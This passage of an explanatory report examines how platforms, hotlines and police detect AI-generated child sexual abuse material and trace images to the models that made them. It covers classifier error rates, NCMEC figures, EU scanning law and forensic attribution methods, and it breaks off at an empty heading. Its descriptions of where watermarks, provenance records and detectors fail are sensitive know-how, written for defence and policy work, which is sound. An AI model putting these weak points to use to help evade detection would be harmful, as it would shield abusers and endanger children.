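AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) reports that the test images were uploads to ChatGPT and that OpenAI cautions other services may get different results. OpenAI has also described using Thorn's classifier to screen uploads to its products. The 48% figure should not be read as a comparison with Thorn's classifier, because the published result refers only to OpenAI's "existing tool".

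Three companies tried the classifier early:

- Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video generators for other businesses, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is a measure of precision above a strict threshold, and it gives no indication of how much abuse scored below it.
- At invideo AI, a service for making videos, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A ban is a decision about an account, so this figure can't be read as the share of flagged images that were CSAM.
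- SafetyKit, which makes moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall without a false positive rate. A classifier that flagged every drawing of a child would have scored 100%.

ROOST reports that the card documents performance on both photographic and AI-generated material in OpenAI's own evaluation. The images flagged at fal and invideo AI probably included some AI-generated ones too, since customers use both services to generate media. SafetyKit's drawings and animations could have been made by hand or by a model. But none of the percentages above covers AI-generated images separately, so a platform can't use them to judge how well the classifier will detect the output of locally run models.

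ROOST also notes weaker results on images of the youngest children and the lack of any test on video. The lack of video testing is a large gap for AI-generated material, because much of what the IWF now finds is video. A platform could extract frames and score them as still images, but each frame adds another chance of a false alarm. A one-minute video sampled once a second gives 60 chances, which could raise a false positive rate of 0.001% per image to as much as 0.06% per video.

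### Pictures that are hard to classify

People's appearance changes gradually, but they legally become adults on a specific birthday. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may look the same age, so a classifier will wrongly flag some adults who look young and miss some minors who look older. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Investigators may eventually identify the person in a photograph and confirm their age. A wholly synthetic person has no real age to check, so two careful reviewers can disagree indefinitely.

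Family photographs create a different problem, because parents take so many of them. Suppose that 50,000 of the 10 million uploads in the earlier example are innocent pictures of undressed toddlers in the bath or on a beach. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of these and nothing else, its overall false positive rate is 0.005%, which looks very good. Yet reviewers would have to view 500 private family pictures to find 85 abuse images. The overall rate hides that the errors fall on one group of users. Kale and colleagues mention children's medical images as another example of innocent material that is difficult to separate from sensitive content.

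A developer could train the classifier to allow more of these pictures, but it might then miss more abuse of very young children, since nudity is a weaker clue in that age group. This may contribute to OpenAI's weaker results for the youngest children, but that is only a guess, and the training data could equally be responsible.

SafetyKit's result suggests that OpenAI's classifier can recognise many sexualised drawings of children. Whether a platform should report a drawing depends on local law, and a single CSAM score does not reflect legal differences. Platforms therefore need either a separate category for drawings or reviewers who know the relevant law.

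Images from unfamiliar generators may be harder still to prepare for. Researchers who build detectors for ordinary AI images can run each new generator themselves and add its output to the training set, but American law forbids them to do this with CSAM. Suitable examples from a model that offenders run at home become available only after the images have surfaced and a hotline or the police have confirmed them, so a classifier trained on past cases is always somewhat behind the generators in use.

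This delay probably matters less for the main score than for the signal that an image is AI-generated. A realistic picture of abuse has much the same content whichever model produced it, but the traces that reveal an AI image vary between generators. Offenders also work together to get round safeguards, as Kale and colleagues note, so a platform can't assume that accuracy measured at launch will last.

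### Research without the images

In their position paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, Kale and colleagues argue that standard AI safety research assumes researchers can obtain the relevant data, make a model produce the harmful output in order to test it, and publish a benchmark for others to use. None of this is possible here. They call the legal restrictions ethical and necessary, but the restrictions mean that most organisations lack the offender data needed to build an accurate classifier, and those that have it lack a public benchmark for evaluating the classifier. AI companies typically disclose only general descriptions of their safeguards. Rebecca Portnoff and two of her co-authors work at Thorn, which makes such a classifier.

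Researchers can answer some questions with harmless substitutes. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate pictures of blonde people and of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses, though no training picture showed both. Kale and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cretu and colleagues that used glasses as a substitute for nudity. In that experiment, text-to-image models could still generate children wearing glasses when 94% of the pictures of children were missing from the training data.

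These experiments matter here because developers use classifiers to remove CSAM from training data. Kale and colleagues regard it as an open question whether removing even 99.9% of it would stop a model from learning to produce it, and a classifier with 85% recall removes far less. Measuring a classifier's recall on CSAM requires testing it on real abuse images rather than substitutes.

Kale and colleagues consider the objection that child safety doesn't need new methods, only more consistent use of existing ones. OpenAI's release gives that objection some support. A hotline provided supervised access to its data, and the company then described its tests in a model card, a format long used for other kinds of AI. The company was able to report a serious weakness without releasing any images. Kale and colleagues also recommend partnerships with hotlines and secure testing by vetted institutions,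 so the two sides largely agree on what to do next.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published results help platforms choose thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers, and help researchers see what most needs improvement. Companies hesitate to publish them because admitting errors invites criticism and perhaps lawsuits, especially for whoever goes first. Rodriguez and colleagues respond that hiding the errors does not protect children from them. They also point to other areas of image recognition, where greater transparency has reduced racial bias.

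A model card is still limited as evidence because the company that made the classifier also ran the tests. Even if Thorn and Google published cards, readers couldn't rank the three tools, because each company would have tested on different images. A hotline could address this by running every company's classifier on the same test set inside the hotline's own secure system and publishing only the scores. It would need to add recent AI-generated images regularly and report the scores for them separately from those for photographs.

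OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarking, and ROOST has started research, led by Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. Her expertise is hard to match, but her connection to Thorn makes it important that others can check the comparison. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund bodies such as NIST, the American standards agency, to establish public benchmarking. An organisation with no classifier of its own to promote would then run the tests.

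## Reviewing, reporting and looking for real children

When software flags an image, a reviewer at the platform usually opens it. If it looks like CSAM, the company removes it and reports it to a hotline. The hotline works out where the uploader or the child might be, and police decide whether to search for someone. Some companies report hash matches automatically, which saves time but passes any false matches on to the hotline.

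### From the platform to the police

American federal law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they become aware of it, but does not require them to search for it. A company that never looks will therefore have little to report. Many of the largest platforms are American, so their reports cover users almost everywhere. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, 77% of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

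Those reports contained 29.4 million images, and more than half were repeats. NCMEC's software recognises files that its analysts have already labelled, so they can concentrate on new ones. The analysts record the type of content, the child's estimated age range and details such as violence, which help police decide what to open first. In 2025 NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The software can't match a newly generated image or a photograph of newly recorded abuse to a labelled file, so both go into the same queue.

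NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. More than 10% of industry reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to show where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies that left out this information in more than half of their reports, including Amazon AI Services, Invoke AI and X.AI, though Amazon and X.AI improved in early 2026. Missing account details matter most when someone made the image with a locally run model, because no company has a log of the prompt and the account that uploaded the image may be the only lead.

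### Deadlines for taking images down

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 gives platforms in the United States 48 hours to act on a valid request to remove NCII or CSAM. Mai and colleagues explain that platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies, and that the Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. The Act covers a child only if the child is identifiable, so it doesn't cover wholly synthetic children. If someone has trained a LoRA on a victim's face, she has to report each new picture, because it isn't an identical copy of one she has already reported.

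The Act is separate from NCMEC's voluntary Take It Down service, despite the name. NCMEC also sends its own removal notices. It sent more than 172,000 in 2025, and the images came down after an average of 2.6 days (about 62 hours), which is longer than the Act allows for a victim's request. Removal times may vary widely, and a few slow hosts could account for much of the average.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires social platforms and search services to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering "priority" illegal content, even before anyone complains. This content includes CSAM and NCII. Once services know of a particular item, they must take reasonable steps to remove it. Ofcom's guidance extends this to links, so the duty still applies when another website stores the picture.

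### Whether platforms may scan in Europe

In the European Union, the dispute is about whether companies may look through private messages at all. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, but a temporary exemption introduced in 2021 let messaging and webmail providers voluntarily scan for CSAM.

That exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against the Commission's proposed extension. Parliament's own position was for a shorter and narrower extension, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced the day after the lapse that they would keep scanning. They had no exemption to rely on for more than three months.

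The Council restored the exemption on 23 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). As of early December 2026, providers may therefore scan messages in the EU that aren't end-to-end encrypted, but they don't have to.

Negotiators are still working on a permanent law. The Council's position leaves out mandatory detection orders, which the Commission and Parliament wanted (eucrim, *CSAM Regulation*). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) lists two other open questions: whether voluntary scanning may look for new material and grooming, and whether it should be limited to specific targets with a judge's approval. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament insists on a judge's approval, while the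 Council and Commission disagree. The talks are due to end on 8 December, but Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, found that important points were still unsettled six days before that date.

Both questions matter a great deal for AI-generated images. If the law permits scanning only for known material, providers could keep matching hashes but couldn't run classifiers on messages, so scanning would miss a newly generated image until someone found it elsewhere and catalogued it. A rule requiring a judge's approval would restrict scanning further, because police would normally need a suspect before any scanning started.

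The privacy objection is also stronger for classifiers than for hashes. Well-configured hash matching rarely exposes an innocent picture to a reviewer, but many of the pictures that classifiers wrongly flag are family photographs, which people send privately because they don't want strangers to see them.

### What encryption hides

With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company's servers cannot read the data they carry, so they cannot hash or score a picture. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of exempt apps.

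An offender can therefore generate an image at home and send it to someone else without any company having a chance to inspect it. The Internet Watch Foundation adds that offenders also share fine-tuned models and training collections over encrypted networks, which is one reason it thinks public counts understate the problem.

Even when an app encrypts messages, a recipient can report them, and the company may still see account details or an unencrypted profile picture. The Internet Watch Foundation favours blocking known CSAM on the user's device, before the app encrypts it. Critics object that an app that inspects messages before encrypting them no longer keeps them private in the usual sense, and that a government could later demand additions to the list of blocked material.

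Platforms can also help each other without reading messages. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched Lantern, a programme that lets companies share signals about accounts that have broken their child-safety rules. These signals include email addresses, usernames, hashes and links. During the pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared links with Meta, which then removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. That figure covers child exploitation generally, not AI material specifically. A signal is a reason to investigate an account, not proof of an offence, so each company has to check for itself. Otherwise, one company's mistake will affect an innocent user on several services.

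### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 CyberTipline reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The breakdown for 2025 shows that the increase in reports that year does not mean offenders made over 20 times as much AI-generated CSAM as in 2024.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports | Could the image come from a home computer? |
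|---|---|---|
| Training data scanned by Amazon | 1.1 million | No, this is material collected for training |
| Training data scanned by other companies | 12,000 | No, for the same reason |
| Users submitting a CSAM file to an AI tool, with no text prompt | 145,000 | Unlikely, since a company saw the upload |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from a file and a text prompt | 30,000 | Unlikely, for the same reason |
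| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | Some could |
| Other uses, such as chatbots | 3,000 | Mostly not |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 | Unknown |

Reports rose by about 1.43 million from 2024 to 2025, and scans of training data account for roughly three-quarters of the increase. The exact share depends on how many of the 2024 reports also came from such scans. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports of all kinds in 2024. The share is about 78% if none of those concerned training data and 75% if all did.

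Excluding reports about training data, at least 318,000 reports remain for 2025. This is several times the total for 2024, but most of the reports with a known cause describe people giving files to AI tools that a company was monitoring. The 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM are the most likely to include images made at home, and they are about 0.5% of the 2025 total including training data. NCMEC's figures are therefore almost no help in judging whether local generation is growing.

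EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives a different total, from the research institute Childlight, which appears to be NCMEC's total minus Amazon's reports. It still includes the 12,000 reports from other companies' training data and the 133,000 in which the AI's role is unknown.

Amazon's reports were also of little use to police. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that they contained neither the file nor its hash. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon replied that scanning training data can't provide the same detail as tools that monitor customers' accounts. This explanation has some merit, because a picture collected from the public web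 isn't linked to a customer. But a web address would at least let NCMEC ask the host to remove the picture, and NCMEC says the better reports of early 2026 made such requests possible.

Part of the confusion comes from the reporting form, which has a single box for "Generative AI". Companies tick it for training data, text prompts and finished images. NCMEC has told Pfefferkorn that it is modernising its systems over several years to allow more detail, though companies will still decide how much to supply.

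Examining the files is a more reliable way to identify AI-generated material than relying on platforms' reports. NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, but the companies that sent them in had marked only about 11,000. Police therefore receive most AI images without any indication from the platform that they are AI-generated.

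### Real children in synthetic pictures

Investigators want to know whether a picture is synthetic because a photograph of an unknown child may be the only sign that someone is abusing that child now. But even an accurate answer isn't enough, because an AI-generated image can show a real child.

NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. An investigator who closed every case labelled "AI" would have missed those offenders.

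Offenders also use AI on recordings of real abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation has seen low-resolution material that someone had sharpened with AI. A detector might correctly find traces of a generative model in such an image even though the abuse it shows really happened. Safer by Thorn warns against ending a review once AI is detected.

Police need to find out whether any part of the picture comes from a real child, and whether that child is already known and safe. If the face belongs to a victim police rescued years ago, they don't need to find her again, but they may need to find whoever made the new image. If it belongs to an unknown child, they have to search for that child, even if a model invented the rest of the scene.

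### How detectors of AI images work

A detector of AI-generated images estimates whether a generative model produced a picture, regardless of what the picture shows. Newsroom America reported that the CSAM classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 includes a signal of this kind. Several companies also sell general-purpose detectors.

Most detectors are classifiers trained on photographs and generated pictures. They learn from differences that people seldom notice. A camera sensor leaves faint noise, which the camera's software processes in characteristic ways. Many open-weight image generators, including Stable Diffusion, save computing power by removing noise from a compressed version of the picture. A network called a decoder then expands the result to full size, which can leave regular patterns in the fine detail.

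Another method uses the generator's own parts. An encoder $E$ compresses the suspect picture $x$, the decoder $D$ expands it again, and the program measures how much has changed:

$$r(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert$$

A picture produced by this decoder tends to change little in the round trip, so a low $r$ suggests that the model, or a related model with the same decoder, made it. Smooth, simple photographs also change little, so a low $r$ isn't proof.

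This method suits locally run models well. A LoRA normally changes the network that removes the noise but not the decoder, so thousands of LoRAs may share the same decoder traces. The investigator needs a copy of the right decoder, which is easy to get for an open-weight model and usually impossible to get for a hosted one. Working out which model or LoRA made the picture is harder than deciding whether any model did.

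### How well detectors and people perform

Detectors work much better on images from generators included in their training data. Park and Owens (2025), in *Community Forensics*, collected images from 4,803 generators, most of them open diffusion models, and found that detection improved as they trained on images from more generators, even when the generators had similar designs. A detector trained only on a base model's images therefore probably misses some features of images from that model's fine-tuned versions.

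Detectors have performed much worse on pictures from the internet than in laboratory tests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues gathered suspected fakes shared online in 2024 and ran leading open-source detectors on them. For images, AUROC was 45% lower than on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size would take a detector from 0.95 to about 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of the estimated accuracy of forensic analysts.

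That test mixes several causes, because the pictures came from newer generators and social media sites had recompressed many of them. Compression discards fine detail that detectors rely on for much of their evidence, so a platform that examines the original upload has an advantage over an investigator who has only a recompressed copy. A police force choosing a detector would want separate scores for new generators and for compressed pictures, because it can retrain the detector for new generators but often can't recover the original file.

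Detectors can mistake a partly edited photograph for either an unedited one or a fully synthetic image. If the edit covers a small area, most of the picture still has a camera's traces, and a detector that gives the whole image a single score may label it a photograph. But some editing tools pass the entire picture through the decoder, which leaves a generator's traces even on parts the user didn't change. The detector may then label the whole picture synthetic when the child's face is authentic. For these images, a detector that marks suspicious regions is more useful than one that gives a single score, although compression also makes the regions harder to find.

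People are not a dependable alternative. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best on portraits and worse on landscapes.

Trained analysts presumably do better than quiz players, but their advantage is shrinking. The Internet Watch Foundation says its analysts now find at most slight blurring in most generated images, which an untrained viewer would miss. Complicated videos with several people still contain mistakes, usually in the background or in secondary figures.

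All of this research uses lawful pictures. It is uncertain how far the results carry over to CSAM, because many CSAM recordings are old, badly lit and heavily compressed after years of sharing.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual names for errors can be misleading here because a detector of AI images treats "AI-generated" as the positive result. Its false positives are photographs wrongly marked as synthetic, and such an error could leave a child with an abuser, whereas a false positive in CSAM detection wastes a reviewer's time.

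Suppose a police unit receives 1,000 new images, of which 200 are photographs of unidentified children and 800 show children who don't exist. It considers setting aside whatever the detector marks as synthetic. At a loose threshold, the detector catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly marks 5% of the photographs. At a strict threshold, it catches 60% of the synthetic images and wrongly marks 0.5% of the photographs.

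| Threshold | Synthetic images set aside | Photographs set aside | Images left to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 720 | 10 | 270 |
| Strict | 480 | 1 | 519 |

If each image takes three hours to investigate, the loose threshold saves 747 more hours than the strict one. It also sets aside nine more photographs of real children, or one for every 83 hours saved, and very few people would accept that trade-off.

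A general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let $p$ be the probability that an image shows a real child who needs finding, $H$ the cost of a pointless search and $L$ the harm of failing to look for that child. Setting the image aside has an expected cost of $pL$, while investigating it has an expected cost of $(1-p)H$ in wasted effort. Setting it aside is the better choice only if

$$p<\frac{H}{H+L}$$

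If missing a child is 100 times as bad as a wasted search, the unit can set an image aside only when $p$ is below about 1%. Of the 249 additional images that the loose threshold sets aside, nine (3.6%) are photographs, so the unit should investigate all 249. The factor of 100 is a moral judgement that can't be derived from testing the detector, and many people would put it far higher.

A large number of synthetic images can make a bad threshold look good. If the unit received 8,000 synthetic images along with the same 200 photographs, the loose threshold would set aside 7,200 synthetic images and the same ten photographs. Photographs would make up 0.14% of the images set aside, compared with 1.4% before, but they would show just as many children.

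Wasted searches can hurt children as well. An investigator who spends a week looking for a child who doesn't exist has less time to look for real ones, so $H$ grows with the backlog. This is the best argument for using a detector and for ordering the queue by its scores. An image with a high "synthetic" score can move down the queue, and a person can still check it for a known victim's face, or for a room that appears in other pictures, before anyone closes the file.

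The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts already lean the cautious way, counting a doubtful image as a photograph unless its source or metadata indicates AI.

### Detectors in police work

Police forces share the images they find, so a mislabelled one can cause trouble for years. Jon Rouse, a former Australian police investigator, warns in CameraForensics' *Detecting AI CSAM* (2025) that AI-generated images can pollute databases such as Britain's CAID and Interpol's ICSE, which specialists use to identify victims. If a synthetic child is entered as a real one, investigators in several countries might search for a child who does not exist.

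Rouse wants detectors to prioritise pictures that seem to show a real child. He also sees a use for software that recognises the same child, location or style in different sets of images, which could link cases that nobody had connected. He expects the most from combining many weak signals, especially for video, and insists that a person check what the software flags. For example, a detector has no information about the suspect's relationship to the child, which may determine how urgent the case is.

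James O'Donnell reported in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2025 that the US Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Crimes Center had awarded a $150,000 contract to Hive, which sells a detector of AI-generated content, to help investigators separate synthetic images from those of real victims.

The evidence that detectors help is still mostly opinion. Rouse has relevant experience, but his interview appeared on the blog of a company that makes tools for investigators, and it gives no figures for hours saved or children found. A contract shows that an agency thought the idea was worth paying for, but it doesn't show how the work turned out.

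Police could test a detector without risking a live case by running it on photographs from solved cases in which they eventually identified the child. They could use copies of the files as they first arrived, with the same compression. The photographs it wrongly marked as synthetic would show how many of those children an investigator relying on it might never have looked for. Police could also run it on images from seized computers that contained the generating software, to see how much searching they could have avoided.

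## Tracing an image to the model that made it

Attribution means establishing which model, or which fine-tune, produced an image. Investigators may want to do this once they decide that an image is synthetic. A match could alert a developer to misuse, direct a hub to a particular file, or link the image to software on a suspect's computer, but these uses require very different levels of precision.

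| Question | Example of an answer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model family? | One of the Stable Diffusion 1 models | Researchers following trends |
| Which base model? | Version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion | The developer who released it |
| Which fine-tune or LoRA? | One particular file on a hub | The hub, or police comparing it with a suspect's files |
| Which person? | The user who ran the model | Police and courts |

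The questions get harder down the table because there are more candidates and they are more alike. Only a modest number of model families are widely used, but Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 publicly hosted model variants that can generate intimate images of individuals without their consent. The last question is the hardest because two people who run the same file with the same settings get essentially the same picture.

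### Records attached to the file

Some image generators write the prompt, the model's name and other settings into each file as metadata. That text may identify the exact fine-tune. But anyone can edit the metadata, and many websites discard it when they process an upload.

A signed provenance record is harder to fake. Kale and colleagues describe C2PA, the main standard, as an open one that uses metadata to record the origin and editing history of digital content. The software that makes a picture calculates a cryptographic hash of it, adds details such as the name of the tool, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture or the record, the check fails.

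Signed records of an image's origin work well for a hosted service, because the secret key never leaves the company's servers. On a home computer, the user decides whether the software writes a record. A developer could include a signing key with the model, but every user would have the key and could sign any picture, so the signature would prove very little. Kale and colleagues also report that offenders remove identifying information from images.

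Investigators can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record, since most cameras and websites don't preserve one either. A valid record can still save them a lot of work. If a hosted service signed the image, police know which company to ask for account details. If a camera signed it, they have good reason to treat it as a photograph and look for the child.

### Watermarks added by the software

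A watermark is a hidden message in the picture itself, so it can remain after the metadata is removed. In a common design, a separate program makes tiny changes to the finished picture, and a detector reads them back as a string of bits. Another method, Tree-Ring, puts a pattern into the noise the model starts from. Its detector runs the generating process backwards to estimate that noise and looks for the pattern.

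The risk of a false match depends on the length of the message and the number of errors the detector accepts. Suppose the message has 32 bits and the detector reads random bits from any unmarked picture. The chance that all 32 agree with the message is about one in 4.3 billion. But compression can corrupt some of the bits in a marked picture, so a practical detector has to tolerate a few mistakes. If it accepts up to four, the chance of a false match becomes

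$$\frac{1}{2^{32}}\sum_{i=0}^{4}\binom{32}{i}\approx\frac{1}{104{,}000}$$

A false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 is very low for a detector looking for one message. But if 100,000 models each had their own message, an unmarked picture would match about one of them by chance. Longer messages reduce this risk but are harder to hide in a picture without visibly damaging it.

Both kinds of watermark depend on software outside the weights, so a user who controls that software can leave the watermark out. Watermarks may still identify pictures from people who keep the default settings, but that probably excludes many of the offenders who take the trouble to avoid hosted services.

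### Watermarks trained into the weights

A developer can also train a watermark into the model, so that its pictures carry the mark without any extra step. Stable Signature does this by retraining the decoder, the network that expands a compressed picture to full size. The training program minimises

$$L = L_{\text{message}}\big(m,\,R(D_m(z))\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{image}}\big(D_m(z),\,D(z)\big)$$

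where $z$ is a compressed picture, $D$ is the original decoder, $D_m$ is the marked one and $R$ is a network that reads the message $m$. The first term is small when the reader recovers the message. The second is small when the marked picture looks like the original, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Kale and colleagues place this step in pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a model. In *DNA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe it as fine-tuning the decoder, so a developer can add the mark cheaply to a finished model just before release. An alternative, Artificial Fingerprints, marks the training pictures, and the model learns to reproduce the mark.

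Mai and colleagues cite four studies on whether these marks survive fine-tuning and describe the findings as mixed. One likely reason is that "fine-tuning" covers several different tests. An ordinary LoRA doesn't change the decoder, so a mark there has a good chance of surviving. A mark that the noise-removing network learned from its training pictures is more likely to be lost, because further training changes the same weights. Researchers have also shown that deliberate attempts to remove a trained-in mark can sometimes succeed.

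Kale and colleagues warn that the better a watermark withstands fine-tuning, the easier it tends to be to copy onto other images. The study they cite for this tested watermarks in text from language models, so the size of the effect in images is uncertain. In a criminal case, one forged mark could link a picture to the wrong model, though a few would hardly affect a survey of thousands of images.

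Partly edited photographs are also difficult because a watermark might show that a model altered the picture but not which part. Kale and colleagues note the lack of robust methods for recording a history of partial edits.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* that watermarks also can't help trace an image if the developer released the model without one. To trace images from the unmarked copies already on home computers, investigators have to use patterns that the models leave unintentionally.

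### Recognising the family

Models from different developers are fairly easy to tell apart under laboratory conditions. *When Anonymity Breaks* examined 150,000 images that 22 models made from 280 prompts. It reports that each model's images form a distinct cluster when converted to embeddings, and that assigning an image to the nearest cluster centre identifies its source with high accuracy. Xu, Zhang and Shi (2025), in *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attributed images to 12 generators. They could also detect the seed, the number that determines the starting noise, which might one day help investigators group images from the same source.

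Some of these differences concern what a model tends to draw, which LoRAs are made to change. In *CSF*, Lee, Koo and Kwak warn that fine-tuning can change style, colour and composition, obscuring the base model's visual fingerprint.

The decoder's traces should be more stable. Some detectors of AI images look for these traces by compressing a picture and expanding it again, but a single round trip can give a misleading result for a smooth photograph. DNA, the method that Wang, Chen and colleagues developed, therefore makes two round trips and divides the first change in the picture by the second:

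$$r=\frac{\ell_1}{\ell_2}$$

If the picture came from this decoder, both changes are small and similar, so $r$ is close to 1. Any other picture changes more on the first trip, which moves it towards something the decoder can produce. The second trip then changes it little, so $r$ is much larger. The program also adjusts $r$ for how smooth the picture is.

Wang and colleagues tested the DNA method on 24 candidate models in six families. They added pictures from three other generators and ordinary photographs to see whether the method would reject unknown sources. It determined whether a picture belonged to one given family with an average accuracy of 98.4%. When the program ran all six tests together and exactly one had to accept the picture, it chose the right family for 92.3% of the candidates' pictures.

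Models in a family usually share a decoder, which is why this method can recognise the family but can't distinguish its members.

### Telling close relatives apart

DNA's second stage compares the networks that remove noise. A captioning program first describes the suspect picture, since the original prompt is usually unknown. DNA then compresses the picture, adds noise that it has generated itself, and has each candidate model estimate that noise. For candidate $j$, the error is

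$$e_j=\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_j(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise actually added, $\varepsilon_j$ is the candidate's estimate, $z_t$ is the noisy compressed picture at step $t$, and $c$ is the caption. The model that made the picture usually has the smallest error, because the picture is typical of what it learned to produce. Every candidate gets the same noise and caption, and the program averages the results over several amounts of noise. It also corrects for models that have generally high or low errors.

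The second stage is much more accurate with a caption. Among five successive versions of Stable Diffusion 1, it identified the right one 65.5% of the time without a caption, 95.1% with an automatic caption, and 97.2% with the real prompt. A random guess would be right 20% of the time.

When Wang and colleagues gave the second stage the correct family, it identified the right model for 96.4% of pictures. The two stages together identified it for 89.1%, compared with 6.8% for the best earlier method. Adding DNA's first stage to that earlier method raised its accuracy to 55.3%, so the new second stage accounts for a good part of the improvement.

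DNA has to be calibrated for each candidate model using pictures from that model. Wang and colleagues used 100 pictures per model, and accuracy fell only to 83.3% when they used five. They made all the pictures from captions of everyday scenes. Police could also use harmless prompts to calibrate DNA for a model specialised in CSAM, but these tests don't show whether it would be as accurate on the abusive pictures that the model was trained to make.

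### Copies from social media

All the DNA results so far come from original files, but investigators often have only a copy that a website has compressed. When Wang and colleagues simulated this compression for one model family, the share of images that DNA traced to the right model fell from 96.4% to 9.2%.

The method failed mostly at recognising the family. When given the correct family, the second stage still identified 82.1% of the compressed pictures. A version of the first stage that measures changes at different levels of detail brought the overall figure back up to 34.6%. In a trial with 100 pictures that had passed through Facebook, it traced 31%.

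The same research group later developed SpCon to make family recognition more robust. SpCon also makes two round trips through the decoder. It then separates the changes into three colours and 16 bands, from broad shapes to fine texture, and compares the two trips in each:

$$z_{k,b}=\log B_b(r_{1,k})-\log B_b(r_{2,k})$$

Here $B_b(r_{1,k})$ measures the change in colour $k$ and band $b$ on the first trip, and $B_b(r_{2,k})$ on the second. If compression scales both changes in a band by the same factor, the factor cancels out. The program compares the resulting 48 numbers with those of reference pictures, some of which the researchers had compressed or otherwise altered.

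Wang and colleagues tested SpCon on seven models with images from three social platforms. The results depended on what reference pictures the program had:

| Reference pictures available | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| From the target model only | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Also from unrelated generators | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Also from the actual competing models | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The middle row is probably the closest to police work, because investigators can collect pictures from many generators but can't be sure they have included the right one. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and 0.75 means that quite a few pictures from other models still score highly. That would be tolerable for choosing which lead to follow first, but evidence against a suspect needs a much stricter threshold. Neither measure gives the false match rate at such a threshold.

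SpCon examines only the decoder, so even a perfect score would not separate one fine-tune from another that shares it.

### When the true source is missing

DNA's second stage assumes that the right model is on its list. To test what happens when it isn't, Wang, Chen and colleagues removed one model at a time and gave DNA that model's pictures. They set the threshold to accept 95% of pictures from the remaining models.

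DNA rejected only 20.3% of the pictures whose source model was missing and attributed the rest to one of the remaining related models. The AUROC for separating known from missing sources averaged 0.65, and in one model family it was 0.55, barely better than guessing.

This is a serious weakness for tracing CSAM because offenders train fine-tunes privately and share them in closed groups, so no investigator will have a complete list. A program that almost always selects a model can look very accurate in laboratory tests, where the correct model is always among the options, and then attribute an image to the wrong fine-tune in practice.

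### Individual LoRAs

There is little evidence on tracing an image to an individual LoRA. Wang and colleagues call attribution within a model family underexplored, and their 24 candidate models include a few fine-tunes but no LoRAs.

Police could in principle use the same method to test wha suspect LoRA was used to make a picture. They would measure how well the base model estimates the noise with and without the LoRA, and a large improvement would suggest that the LoRA was used. But a LoRA trained on one child's face might improve the estimate for any picture of that child, including a photograph or a picture made with somebody else's LoRA. The result might therefore be better evidence of which child is in the picture than of which LoRA was used to make it.

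Users can also combine LoRAs. Someone with 20 of them who uses up to three at a time has 1,351 possible combinations, not counting the strengths at which each could be applied. An investigator who tested the 20 files only one at a time could miss the combination that made the image.

### From a fine-tune to its parent

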